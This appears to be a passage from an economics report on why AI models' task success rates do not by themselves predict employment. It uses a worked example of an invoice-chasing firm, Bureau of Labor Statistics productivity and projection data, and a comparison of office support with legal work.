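Even perfect success rates would not predict employment by themselves. An invented firm has 100 clerks who chase unpaid invoices for small businesses, each working 40 hours a week. Every case needs a letter, which takes an hour to write, and an hour of phone calls. A model drafts the letters, and success means that a clerk would send the draft without edits. Checking a draft takes 0.2 hours, and the clerk writes the letter from scratch if the draft fails:

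hours per case = 1 + 0.2 + (1 − success rate) × 1

With a success rate of 60%, a case takes 1.6 hours and the firm handles 2,500 cases a week. If a better model raises the rate to 80%, a case takes 1.4 hours, or 12.5% less, and the firm needs about 88 clerks to handle the same 2,500 cases.

But the service is now cheaper to provide, and more small businesses may want it at a lower price. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 1 means that a 1% fall in price raises demand by about 1%. If the price falls in line with the hours per case:

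clerks needed = 100 × (1.4 ÷ 1.6)^(1 − elasticity)

| Elasticity of demand | Cases per week | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 2,673 | 94 |
| 1 | 2,857 | 100 |
| 2 | 3,265 | 114 |

The same improvement in the model can therefore cut the workforce by an eighth or increase it by a seventh. Which of these happens depends on the customers, so it can't be determined by testing the model.

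The phone calls also limit the job losses. Even if the model's letters always succeeded, each case would still take 1.2 hours, so the firm would need 75 clerks for its original 2,500 cases. A clerk's hour on the phone also becomes more valuable, because the calls now hold up the next case. Gans and Goldfarb, whose work Anthropic cites, argue that in jobs where one bad step spoils the whole result, AI may affect employment only once it has reached every task.

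Pay can move in the opposite direction from employment. Autor and Thompson (2025), whose argument Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise, say that the effect depends on how much expertise the automated tasks require. Suppose writing the letters is easier than negotiating by phone. Automating the letters leaves a more skilled job, so the firm may employ fewer clerks and pay them more. If the letters instead required legal knowledge, automating them would let people without that knowledge do the job, and pay might fall even if the firm hired more clerks.

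Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these two effects may be cancelling out in their pay data, or that wages may be slow to adjust. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. A stable average wage is therefore weak evidence that AI has not affected an occupation.

### Productivity and the official projections

If AI saves people time without reducing employment, the gain should eventually appear in productivity, which is output per hour worked. Nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, November 2026). This figure doesn't separate AI's contribution from other causes.

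Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure from the same month, but it is a quarterly change expressed as an annual rate. Output per hour rose by about 0.9% during the quarter. The yearly figure of 2.1% implies that productivity grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6% over the previous three quarters. Quarterly rates vary too much to attribute one good quarter to AI.

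A yearly productivity rise of 2.1% could still include a useful contribution from AI. If the 45% of workers who use AI at work saved 4% of their hours and spent that time on equally valuable work, output per hour would rise by about 1.8% in total. Over three years, that is 0.6 percentage points a year, which ordinary fluctuations could hide. SIEPR adds that productivity can fall at first when firms adopt a new technology, because they spend time and money reorganising before they see much benefit.

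The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes employment projections, which are poorly suited to forecasting AI's effects, though people sometimes use them that way. *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, assumes that technology and productivity will advance at their historical pace and that the economy will be at full employment in 2035. The Bureau adjusts its projections for individual occupations to account for AI only where it finds convincing evidence. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past.

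As one check on its measure of observed exposure, Anthropic compared it with employment projections from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For every ten percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth through 2034 was 0.6 points lower. But the Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that its staff use estimates of AI exposure to help decide which occupations to research. The agreement may therefore be partly circular, which weakens the check.

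The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorted 831 occupations into four levels of AI exposure alongside its new projections. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five outside sources. Two are based on chatbot use, and the other three are theoretical and assume capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier. The Bureau says the categories don't forecast employment, wages or productivity. For example, TechInformed points out that the Bureau expects employment to fall by 5% for customer service representatives and grow by nearly 4% for web developers, though both occupations have "very high" exposure.

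Measured success rates are no better a guide to the employment projections. In the MIT FutureTech survey, experienced workers found 63.9% of AI answers usable without edits in office support, and 64.9% in the job family that includes doctors and nurses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will fall 4.0% in office support by 2035 and rise 8.0% in that healthcare family. Most of the difference comes from an ageing population needing more care, which tests of AI do not measure.

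### Office support and legal work side by side

The Office and Administrative Support and Legal job families are useful to compare because both mostly involve working with documents but differ in training, pay and regulation. The government's annual employer survey is poorly suited to measuring recent changes in either, because its estimates for two consecutive years share four of their six rounds of data. The table therefore uses American payroll data and Danish records where they cover these occupations.

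| | Office and Administrative Support | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| MIT survey: answers usable without edits | 63.9% | 49.8% |
| US adoption | 30.1% of customer service representatives; 7.6% of receptionists | About half of people who research laws and precedents, for that activity |
| US employment since November 2022 | Customer service representatives: down at ages 22 to 30, up at older ages | The payroll dashboard charts no legal occupation |
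| Effect of AI use on earnings and hours, Denmark, to December 2024 | None found for office clerks or customer support specialists | None found for legal professionals |
| Official US projection, 2025–35 | Down 4.0%, or 752,100 jobs | Legal services are among the areas where expected AI changes are concentrated |

Models do relatively well on office work in the MIT survey, and the payroll data show employment falling among young office support workers. This fits the idea that employment falls first where AI succeeds most often, but two job families are too few to establish a pattern. Software development fits the idea poorly, because employment has also fallen sharply among young developers even though computing has one of the lower success rates in the survey. Strict grading by lawyers may explain part of the low score for legal work.

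Other technologies, some much older than ChatGPT, could also explain part of the projected fall in office employment. According to TechInformed, the Bureau expects switchboard operators to lose work to automated phone systems, and data entry clerks to lose work to a mix of AI, mobile data capture and software that reads scanned text.

The Danish results are the only figures in the table that compare AI users with similar non-users in both kinds of work. They show no sign of a difference between the two kinds, even though models score 14 percentage points higher on office work in the MIT survey. But the estimates for single occupations are less precise than the overall one, so a modest difference between clerks and lawyers could have been missed. The records also end before most of the models in use today existed.

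Legal secretaries work in law firms, but the official classification puts them in Office and Administrative Support. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* projects that their employment will decline. If a law firm uses AI to draft routine letters and then employs fewer secretaries, the loss will appear under office work, and employment in the legal job family won't change.
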